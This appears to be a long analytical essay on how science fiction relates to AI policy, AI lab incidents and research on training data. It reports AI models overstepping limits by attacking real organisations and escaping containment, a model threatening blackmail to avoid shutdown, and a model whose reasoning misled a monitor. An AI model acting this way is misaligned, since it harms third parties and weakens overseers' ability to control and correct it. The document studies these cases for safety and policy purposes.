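The experiments give little support to the idea that a scary name or a reminder of the Terminator explains why so many people oppose autonomous weapons. They leave open whether decades of films have gradually made whole populations more wary. But public opinion does not explain what happened in Geneva, where decisions required consensus and the views of a few delegations and the people who instruct them counted most. Most Americans opposed the weapons in the campaign's own 2020 poll, yet their government still resisted binding rules in 2026.

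Those people are too few for an ordinary survey, and they have little reason to tell a researcher that a film affected their judgement. Fiction could matter less among them than among the volunteers, because they know the technology better and have interests to defend. It could also matter more, because one official can change a policy alone. An opinion poll would miss that influence, since it would have counted Reagan as a single viewer when he asked his question after watching *WarGames*.

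Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, writes in a book quoted by the Estonian defence institute ICDS (2018) that he is "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate on autonomous weapons". He is describing the debate, however, and does not trace any clause of the directive to a film. He can only wonder how the arguments would have gone if James Cameron had never made the films.

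Interviews like Carpenter's are a better way to study officials than another poll, because she asked a small group of professionals about a particular decision and learned that fear of ridicule had delayed it. Nobody has interviewed officials in this way from the governments that blocked the treaty mandate. According to Løvold, the head of Russia's delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. To find out whether fiction played any part, a researcher would have to start with whoever wrote his instructions.

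## Loss of control in law and in company practice, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within four months AI researchers were publicly warning that people might lose control of such systems. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning.

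In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 and asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It did not explain how losing control of an AI system would lead to losing control of everything else, a gap that Chin and colleagues complained about. No major laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had registered his own AI company earlier that month.

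In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. None of them had signed the March letter, which asked them to stop work. The new statement was much easier to sign because it did not specify how AI might cause extinction or what anyone should do about it.

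Neither text mentions a film or a novel, but people often did when discussing these texts. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner pointed to the investor Ian Hogarth, who had warned of "God-like AI" in the Financial Times and referred to *Jurassic Park*. Drezner argued that people judge a new danger by the examples that come to mind most easily, and that history offers few examples of a new technology threatening everyone. Two months after publishing his article, Hogarth became chair of the British government's new AI taskforce.

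### What Biden watched and Vance read

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him, said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

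Reed's account is first-hand, but he did not say that the film changed the order. He said Biden had other reasons to be worried. The president's cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings, and Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and heard software imitate a voice from a three-second sample. Boak and O'Brien connect those demonstrations to the order's section on labelling AI-generated material, but they do not connect the film to any part of the order.

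One clause of the order does resemble the plot, because it counts a model as dangerous if it could evade human control through deception, as the Entity does. But the drafters did not need a film for that idea, because in March 2023, four months before the film opened, OpenAI had published the results of a test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help.

The evidence is weaker than for Reagan and *WarGames*, because nobody has reported that Biden asked a question or ordered a study after the film. In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, Drezner collected headlines from the following days, including one that said Biden had apparently started taking AI seriously after seeing it. He found that the articles under them, half a dozen in all, added nothing about the order to the original report, which relied on one witness. President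 Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Vice President JD Vance's testimony is about a forecast he read, *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four others published in April 2025. It is written as a story in which an American company, with a Chinese rival close behind, uses AI to speed up its own research until its systems pursue aims that nobody gave them. In one of the two endings, the company races on and the AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other, the Americans slow down and keep control.

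That May, Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times, who had recently had Kokotajlo on his podcast, that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Zvi quoted the exchange in the newsletter *AI #117* and found the answer better than he had expected, because Vance left open the possibility of a pause if China joined.

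Vance himself said that he had read the story, whereas an aide described Biden's reaction. But Vance did not claim that it had changed his mind. Although his worry about China matches the plot, officials in Washington had been talking about a technological race with China for years. In the same interview, he spent more time talking about teenagers who might prefer chatbots to each other. The administration had opposed heavy regulation of AI before he read the story, and it continued to do so.

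By September 2026 Vance was using older imagery, telling a Christian podcaster that he sensed "weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). He was uneasy about a burial ceremony that people had held for a retired model. This fear was about how people treat machines, and it led to no proposal for controlling them.

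### Five legal texts

Meanwhile, legislators were writing definitions based on the idea. Each of the five texts below describes a loss of control, or the kind of system that might cause one, but their remedies differ.

| Text | What it is worried about | Main remedy | Image the remedy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | A model that does grave harm with little human oversight | A full shutdown | Literal-minded servant |
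| EU code of practice, 2025 | People who can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Risk assessments and outside testing | Hidden mechanism |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A model that evades its developer's or user's control | Published safety plans and incident reports | Hidden mechanism |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Safety plans and faster incident reports | Hidden mechanism |
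| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 | Superintelligent AI and systems with "precursor" traits | Prohibition | Rebellious machine |

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training began, the developer had to be able to promptly shut down the training and every copy of the model it controlled. Owners of large computing centres needed the same power over customers who trained such models. The shutdown requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, so shutting down a publicly released model would have been only partly effective.

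The bill also told developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. No other provision in the five main remedies addresses dependence on AI. A company that could switch off its model in a minute might hesitate if hospitals or power networks relied on it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it selected models by size and cost, ignored whether they were used in risky settings, and might give the public a false sense of security. He was right that a small model can do harm in a risky setting. But a shutdown requirement matters most for models powerful enough to do damage their makers did not foresee, and in 2024 size was a reasonable, if rough, way to identify them.

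The EU code, published in July 2025, gives makers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its definition of loss of control is close to the one in this history, but leaves out whether people can see what a system is doing and whether they can act in time. The code lists possible sources of the danger that suggest a rebellious machine, including deception, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed. It addresses them mostly through inspection. Companies that sign must look for such tendencies, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and usually let outsiders test their most capable models. Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires a means of stopping high-risk systems.

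California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It has no shutdown requirement. Large developers have to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Loss of control, which the law does not define, counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

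New York's legislature had passed a broader definition of a reportable incident in June 2025. It would have included a model acting without a user's request, if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026, proposing a ban in a bill that Congress has not passed. A ban suits a machine that might resist being stopped, because it does not rely on anyone noticing a fault or reaching a switch. But it is hard to decide what to forbid before anyone has built it. In November, the magazine Reason objected that the ban would criminalise today's AI. That month, Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, the process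 Good had described in 1965.

The clearest influence on these texts came from people who had publicly warned about AI. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047 a year after the centre published its statement on extinction. Bengio, who had signed both that statement and the pause letter, led one of the groups of experts who drafted the EU code. Their arguments owed more to Bostrom and to laboratory tests than to fictional machines such as the Entity. Where the wording resembles a robot story, such stories may have made the danger easier to imagine, but the drafts contain no evidence that any clause came from one.

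### Incidents in the laboratories

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its own models had entered the systems of three real organisations.

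Anthropic's models had been doing security exercises in which they had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercises, so they did have access. None of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. A later search of about 481 million records confirmed a fourth case that the company's first scan had missed.

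At first Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they thought everything was simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and admitted that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Its researchers had rerun the most serious case, involving a model called Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the record, with stronger hints that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

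In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. In a separate case, an unreleased research model stopped as soon as it concluded that the systems were real, but it continued in most repeat runs.

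Anthropic found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they pursued their task recklessly. In the four cases, it found no attempt to conceal anything, no cooperation between models and no aim beyond the exercise.

These findings fit the story of the literal-minded servant better than that of the rebellious machine. The models did what the exercise asked, but on real systems where nobody wanted them to do it. Clearer instructions would probably have helped with Opus 4.7. They might have helped less with Mythos 5, which kept finding reasons to treat real systems as imaginary. In this it differed from the enchanted broom in Goethe's poem, which caused a flood simply by following its order.

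Anthropic tested a new monitoring program, which reads a model's written reasoning, on the records of its main incidents. The program missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning convinced it that the surroundings were simulated. This result comes closer to the story of the sealed computer that talks its keeper into opening the door, although nothing suggests that the model was addressing a monitor. The finding is a good reason to have monitors check what a model does as well as what it writes.

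Anthropic was judging its own products, and it has hired METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. Anthropic's account is still more damaging to the company than the one it gave in July. The company also reports that its pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this serious. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

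### OpenAI's pauses and the 35-second halt

OpenAI paused twice in 2026 after incidents of its own, although it had not paused in 2023 when 30,000 people asked the industry to. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had stopped training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and had introduced a new rule. The rule required automated monitors to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff to pause the run if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

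A month later an agent in training reached the public internet through a gap in the filters meant to confine it to a stored copy of the web, and used a public chatbot service. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI said its safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had also failed.

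OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Around the same time, it disclosed that agents searching American government websites had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes an agent that found public information from the financial regulator and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The agent's action needed explaining, even though it was not a rebellion.

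According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company's most advanced models now train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order to halt. The August rule allowed up to an hour between detecting a problem and deciding to pause, about 100 times as long as the halt. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could also have stopped the machines at once, but he learned too late that he should. OpenAI has partly addressed this problem by making a run stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Like a stock exchange's circuit breaker, this covers one recognised danger. Stopping a run for other kinds of misconduct still depends on somebody noticing.

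OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue certain kinds of advanced training. The September incident is a fair test of the idea. The safety document did not prevent the escape, because one of its assumptions was false. But the company had written the assumption down, so it knew at once which part of its argument had failed.

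Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its main safety framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the concerns in it were theoretical. The leading companies have since signed a letter in favour of "pacing" AI development, a milder word than the "pause" of 2023. Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

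Anthropic's four incidents would probably not have triggered California's reporting rule for loss of control, because nobody has reported a death or an injury. The rule on deception probably would not have applied either, since the company found no attempt by the models to deceive it. The public learned of the incidents because the companies disclosed them voluntarily.

### Three narratives and the rules they leave out

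Oldenburg and Papyshev offer a reason why laws might miss such cases. They argue that each of the three manifestos they studied treats the future as settled unless the world adopts the remedy it proposes, which makes every other kind of rule look pointless or harmful.

If the only safe course is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's global "off switch", rules for particular uses, such as hiring or policing, matter little. Most of the power would go to governments and experts acting together. The institute's best argument is that societies usually learn from accidents, but some accidents might leave nobody able to learn. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge the difficulty. American nuclear regulators could revise their rules after Three Mile Island, but regulators would have no such chance after a superintelligent system had taken power. Anthropic's admission that its testing had missed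 a serious fault strengthens the argument, although people could find and study that fault afterwards.

Marc Andreessen's manifesto goes to the other extreme. If regulation can only delay progress, there is no reason to ask which rules are good. The strongest argument for his side is that delay also harms people. A patient who dies because a treatment arrived two years late does not appear in any incident report, so regulators are likely to underestimate the harm caused by caution. Vance's question about China adds a practical point, since a country that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. These are reasons to weigh the harm each rule could do, but they do not show that the harm is always too great. OpenAI's pause in September, for example, lasted less than two weeks.

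The Distributed AI Research Institute expects AI to deepen existing inequality unless the communities it affects gain power over research. Oldenburg and Papyshev think this view can lead to the belief that ordinary reform is useless, but they also credit critical scholars with influencing the AI Act, which suggests that many of these scholars still think reform is worthwhile. The institute's strongest argument is that some harms already have known victims, such as workers monitored by their employers or people misidentified by the police. It can also object that talk of escaping machines draws attention away from the people in charge. In Anthropic's exercises, for example, people left the internet connected and failed to say which systems were off limits. Sometimes the right decision is not to build a system at all, and people debating how to control it may never consider that option.

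The narrowing is easier to see in the manifestos than in the laws. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit they cannot explain how such ideas reach policymakers. They also say that Britain's AI Security Institute works on both loss of control and bias, so an institution can draw on more than one narrative.

They would prefer governments to try out rules on a small scale, record what goes wrong, compensate the people harmed and revise the rules as evidence accumulates. This approach would have been hard to apply to loss of control in 2023, when there was almost nothing to record. It is easier now, but only if regulators hear about failures that hurt nobody, because a state that requires reports only after a death or an injury will have much less to learn from. NORAD, for example, changed its test message after alarms in which no one died.

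## Stories about AI as training data for AI

In all the cases so far, a story could affect a machine only through the decisions of someone who knew the story, such as a president or an engineer. Stories can affect language models more directly, because developers train these models on enormous collections of text, including novels, film reviews and essays about how an AI might deceive its makers. A model may learn from this text how people expect an AI to behave, and then behave that way.

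Anthropic found an odd example while testing an early version of Claude Opus 4, which it released in 2025. Researchers had earlier published about 150,000 transcripts of an experiment on deceptive behaviour, set in a fictional scenario where a chicken producer called Jones Foods was involved in the model's training. The transcripts got into Claude Opus 4's training text without the instructions that explained the fiction, and the early version sometimes treated the scenario as real. When a tester used the experiment's format and asked how it was doing, it first wrote a private reminder to prioritise Jones Foods' interests, then replied that it was doing well.

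Anthropic removed most of this behaviour with further training. Its small follow-up experiments suggested that the transcripts had not made the model behave worse in general, and the model had apparently learned the story's details without learning to act like its characters.

### From text to conduct

Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model predicts how a piece of text continues, and the training program adjusts it to make the actual continuation more likely. Some developers then add midtraining, in which the model still predicts text, but from a smaller, chosen set of documents. In later training, developers show the model how a helpful assistant answers and reward it for good answers or solved problems.

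A model can predict text more easily if it can tell what sort of person is speaking, because speakers are fairly consistent. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) describes a theory, based on this observation, that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and later training builds the assistant out of them. If this is right, the assistant may behave like the AI characters in its pretraining text in situations that later training did not cover.

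In March 2025, Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, used the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the danger that writing about misaligned AI could help produce it. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers or users did not intend.

### Changing only the text about AI

Researchers can test how stories influence an AI model by training the same model on different text, whereas historians cannot run a similar experiment on the influence of *Dr. Strangelove* in the 1960s. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. Each model learned from about 500 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most of the text about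 AI. For two more, they added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that described AI systems behaving badly or well in high-stakes situations.

They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. Another language model had written the questions from texts on AI safety, including *AI 2027*, the story that Vice President Vance read. The researchers based the invented documents on the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources. They wrote none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook.

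| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions, while the bad documents had a small effect that did not. A model that picked its answers at random would score 50 per cent, so the ordinary model's 45 per cent may mean that it had no firm expectation about how an AI behaves, rather than a fairly bad one.

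Later training narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the researchers told the trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good documents chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Strangely, the model trained on the bad documents now chose it 21 per cent of the time, less often than the ordinary model. Timing seems to matter, since models that got the bad documents only near the end of pretraining still chose the misaligned action about 42 per cent of the time after the same later training. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

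The experiment is a less direct test of old stories than it appears, because most of the added documents resembled articles and reports about the same situations used in the test. Actual stories, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, worked much less well. The researchers suggest this is because much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, or because a small model cannot apply the lesson of a river journey to a question about its successor.

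The models were far smaller than the leading ones and could not carry out long tasks, so the test measured which of two actions they picked, not what they would do with access to a company's email. The researchers trained each version only once because of the cost, and their later training left out the reinforcement learning on hard problems that leading companies now use heavily.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, addressed some of these limits. The company trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on some of the same documents, then used reinforcement learning to train it on mathematics and code. On the original questions, the good documents still improved results and the bad ones still worsened them, but both effects were smaller. In ordinary conversations, the two kinds of document mostly produced similar results, which were at least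 as good as those without either. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI tentatively suggests that any writing about misalignment makes the subject more prominent in the model, which may help later training discourage misalignment. If so, a story about a treacherous AI could do some good. The company left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its result does not establish what would happen in a finished product.

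### The blackmail test

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4. The model was placed in a fictional company, where it read the company's email and found that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair. It often threatened to expose the affair. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

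In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the behaviour. Anthropic's training in good conduct might have accidentally rewarded it, it might have carried over from training in other skills, or the safety training might have had a gap that left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, whereas in the test it could send email by itself. More training of the usual kind also improved the model's conduct, which counts against the first two explanations.

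The researchers think the fallback occurs because the model treats the scenario as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continues it as such stories usually go. As evidence, they changed the AI's name in a related scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Safety training had apparently linked good conduct to a particular character, and changing the name weakened that link. But misconduct was still fairly common under the name Claude, so the name change explains only part of the behavior.

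They also tried to change the model's default behaviour by training it on generated stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Many showed the AI setting boundaries or dealing with self-criticism in ordinary difficult conversations, and none was specifically about blackmail. Training on these stories and a large set of documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

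So training a model on new text, including new fiction, can improve its behavior in situations the text does not describe. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which feature of the stories matters, and suggest that any stories about kind, ethical AI might have the same effect.

The researchers also tested remedies other than fiction, some of which may have worked as well or better. Training a model on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios cut misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent, averaged over three tests. When the examples included the reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a small set of conversations in which the AI advises a person with an ethical dilemma brought it down to about 1 per cent. These figures come from different experiments than the blackmail figures, so the methods cannot be ranked exactly, but the results suggest that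 a model can learn the reasons for good conduct without fiction.

### Who blamed science fiction

The claim that old science fiction caused the blackmail has much less support. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction, but they did not test this. New stories could improve a model's conduct even if old ones had done no harm.

A direct test would compare how often two models resorted to blackmail after identical training, except that one was pretrained without science fiction. Tice and colleagues came closest by training a model on filtered text, but their filter removed news, technical articles and safety research along with the fiction. Blackmail over an affair is also a stock plot in thrillers about people, so a model could have learned it there and applied it to an AI facing replacement.

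Headlines presented the guess as a finding. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, reported in Euronews that Anthropic thought it had found the reason for the blackmail attempts in fictional stories online. The Next Web wrote that the company had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction. Anthropic encouraged this reading. In a social media post quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, the company named "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" as the "original source" of the behaviour.

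The two accounts can both be true, since a gap in safety training would let the model fall back on behavior learned in pretraining, and it might have learned that behavior from stories. But they direct attention to different people, as Entman's idea of framing would predict. One points to Anthropic, which was responsible for the gap and could close it. The other points to novelists, who had no reason to think that a machine would learn from their books, which nobody can now withdraw.

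### Filter, balance or leave alone

Developers could filter writing about dangerous AI out of the training text, balance it with other writing, or leave it alone. A crude filter removes a lot of text. Tice and colleagues tried to catch every negative portrayal of AI with a list of keywords, which flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents. Technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most common triggers. One discarded article reported a public meeting on the ethics of military AI. Tice and colleagues say such a filter is probably unsuitable for a commercial model.

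Anyone designing a more careful filter would still have to decide which stories to remove. HAL 9000 would be removed, but Wiener's bottle factory is a harder case because it contains a warning and no villain. A model trained without that warning might be worse at helping an engineer look for the same fault. The keyword list also discarded any document that mentioned OpenAI or Anthropic. If a company used such a list, its model would learn nothing about the company's own accidents and would give poor answers about the dangers of AI.

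Filtering may also fail to prevent the behavior it targets. Tice and colleagues point out that their good documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it, whereas a model trained on filtered text has rarely seen an AI face that choice. Adding good documents worked far better than filtering, and doing both was only slightly better than adding the documents alone. Adding them lowered average scores on general abilities by two to four percentage points, which a company competing for customers would notice.

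Some material is still worth removing from training data. Detailed accounts of how monitors read a model's reasoning could help a model work out when someone is watching. Publishing a test can also ruin it, as Anthropic found when it could no longer rely on the Jones Foods tests for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic now puts a machine-readable marker in the transcripts it releases so that developers can exclude them. This takes very little effort but works only if developers look for the marker.

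Developers can change what a model learns from a text without removing it from the training data. The Transformer article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes labelling stories about AI as good or bad during pretraining, so that a model can learn the pattern of a bad story without imitating it. Minder and colleagues kept harmful documents of all kinds and inserted short comments on them, written in the voice of an assistant that follows a constitution. They added comments to about a tenth of the training documents, and half of the documents they commented on were harmless. Their models, which had up to 3 billion parameters, followed the constitution better than a model trained without the harmful documents.

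Minder and colleagues also found that adding comments throughout pretraining led to safer choices in moral dilemmas than adding them only at the end. This advantage grew from about 4 to 19 percentage points when they used a larger model and more text. Tice and colleagues had found that late additions gave most of the benefit. The two groups used different material and tests, so it is not yet clear how early a developer has to start.

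Balancing the text a model learns from cannot replace sound later training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 110 billion parameters to choose crews for trading ships. Documents in midtraining taught one model to follow a fair-minded charter instead of choosing the cheapest crew. After later training on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13 per cent. In conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

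None of this is a good reason to stop writing about dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has answered critics who said its story might help cause the disaster it describes. It argues that later training matters much more than pretraining, that one more story adds very little to the training data, and that developers can clean their data if the problem proves serious. The first argument is too confident, since the blackmail test showed what can happen where later training has a gap. The second is sound, since Tice and colleagues produced their effects by adding about five billion tokens, roughly as much text as 25,000 long novels.

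Turner, who drew attention to the danger, agrees about the remedy. He added a notice to his essay asking people to intervene in AI training rather than in human conversations, and he doubts that self-censorship could make a noticeable difference among trillions of tokens. Self-censorship would also deprive human readers of the warnings, whereas if a developer leaves *AI 2027* out of a training set, people such as the vice president can still read it.

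## Arguments from history in the present debate

Many people judge a warning such as *AI 2027* by what happened to earlier ones. Some point out that past alarms about machines came to nothing, or that this one began in the cinema. Others object that talk of superintelligent machines helps the companies trying to build them. People who want stricter control cite their own precedents, chiefly the 1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control and the rules biologists wrote for genetic engineering in 1975.

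### Earlier panics

Brookings' *History’s message about regulating AI* compares Elon Musk's remark about summoning the demon with earlier warnings about new technology. In the sixteenth century, an English vicar told his congregation that they must root out printing or it would root them out. An Ohio school board called the steam railway a device of Satan. During testing of the first telegraph line, Baltimore clergy preached against it so fiercely that Samuel Morse's assistant feared a riot.

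The newsletter Pessimists Archive adds Norbert Wiener to the list. In 1949 The New York Times asked him for an article on the coming machine age, then turned down two drafts. Wiener predicted factories almost without workers and an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". The newsletter concludes that his prophecies failed, as Samuel Butler's had, and that people always believe their own case is different.

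Some people argue that because most alarms about new technology were false, this one probably is too. That is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing else about a case, but the result depends on who chose the examples. People who compile lists of past panics tend to choose warnings that proved foolish. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers, and in 1925 doctors warned that lead in petrol would poison the public. Both warnings were right, and governments took most of a century to act on them fully. They are missing from the lists because nobody calls them panics, and so are warnings about exploding steamboat boilers.

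Arguments from history also depend on how past predictions are scored. Butler called his own prophecy absurd, so he is an odd example of a failed prophet. Wiener has so far been wrong about mass unemployment, but the flash crash of 2010 bore out his warning about machines that follow orders literally. His worst fear, a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons, remains untested because no government is known to have built one.

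The psychologist Amy Orben described a recurring pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). A new technology worries the public, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start from scratch. Before they finish, public attention moves to a newer technology. One of her examples is a 1941 study that judged more than half the children in it to be severely addicted to radio crime dramas. Orben's complaint is that the evidence arrives too late to guide policy, which is a reason to begin research earlier. Her argument supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because it leaves open whether a particular worry is right.

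### The quiet night of 1 January 2000

Some alarms look false because people acted on them. The "Y2K" problem arose because programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong when the date came, and many people decided that the problem had been a panic.

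The Y2K fault did cause harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield that nobody had properly repaired miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But countries such as Italy, which started repairs late and spent much less, also had few serious failures. They may have relied less on computers, or used software that suppliers had already corrected for customers elsewhere. The lack of widespread failures on 1 January 2000 therefore does not prove whether the repairs prevented a disaster or were a waste.

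A count of past alarms needs to separate out the cases in which people prepared, such as Y2K. But Y2K makes preparation look easier than it would be for future AI. Engineers knew what the fault was and when it would occur, and they could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. Nobody can run a comparable test on a machine more capable than any that exists.

### What twenty false alarms would prove

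Suppose the sceptics' list is fair and contains 20 alarms, none of which came true. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no true alarms in 20, the chance that the next one is true is 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent.

After 20 false alarms, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next alarm is true at 1/22 rather than zero, because a run of false alarms fits more than one underlying rate. The rule first treats every rate, from never to always, as equally likely, then averages the rates after weighting each by how likely it was to produce the record. A run of 20 false alarms would occur only about once in 87 attempts if 20 per cent of alarms were true, but more than half the time if 3 per cent were, so the 20 per cent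 rate gets very little weight in the average.

If one disputed alarm on the list of 20 turns out to have been true, the figure doubles to 2/22, or about 9 per cent. If the sceptic instead finds 80 more false alarms and no true ones, it falls to 1/102, or about 1 per cent.

The rule also assumes that the alarms are alike. A vicar who feared for the faith and an engineer who has watched her own system ignore an instruction do not obviously have similar grounds for alarm. The heads of the leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, whereas printers did not warn people against the press. The executives may have had commercial reasons to sign, but past panics are not evidence of whether they did.

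Extinction raises a further problem for arguments from history, because if an earlier alarm about the end of humanity had come true, nobody would be here to record it. Survivors will always find that no such alarm has come true, even if they survived only by luck.

The 4.5 per cent figure is the probability one would assign from a long run of false alarms alone. People have a good deal of other evidence, so it is not an estimate of the danger from AI. It does show how little the sceptics' argument proves, even on their own terms. Few people would board an aircraft with a 4.5 per cent chance of crashing, even though the same chance of wasting some money would hardly matter.

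The Brookings essay draws two lessons, "Don't panic and don't stand still", and says history supports Musk's request for regulatory oversight. It recommends that governments regulate a technology's effects and leave the technology itself alone, which it says they did with railways. That is only partly true. In 1893 Congress required American trains to have automatic couplers and power brakes, because the old equipment was killing railwaymen. Regulating effects works well for prices or privacy, but less well when the effect comes too fast for anyone to correct.

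### Fears that came from fiction

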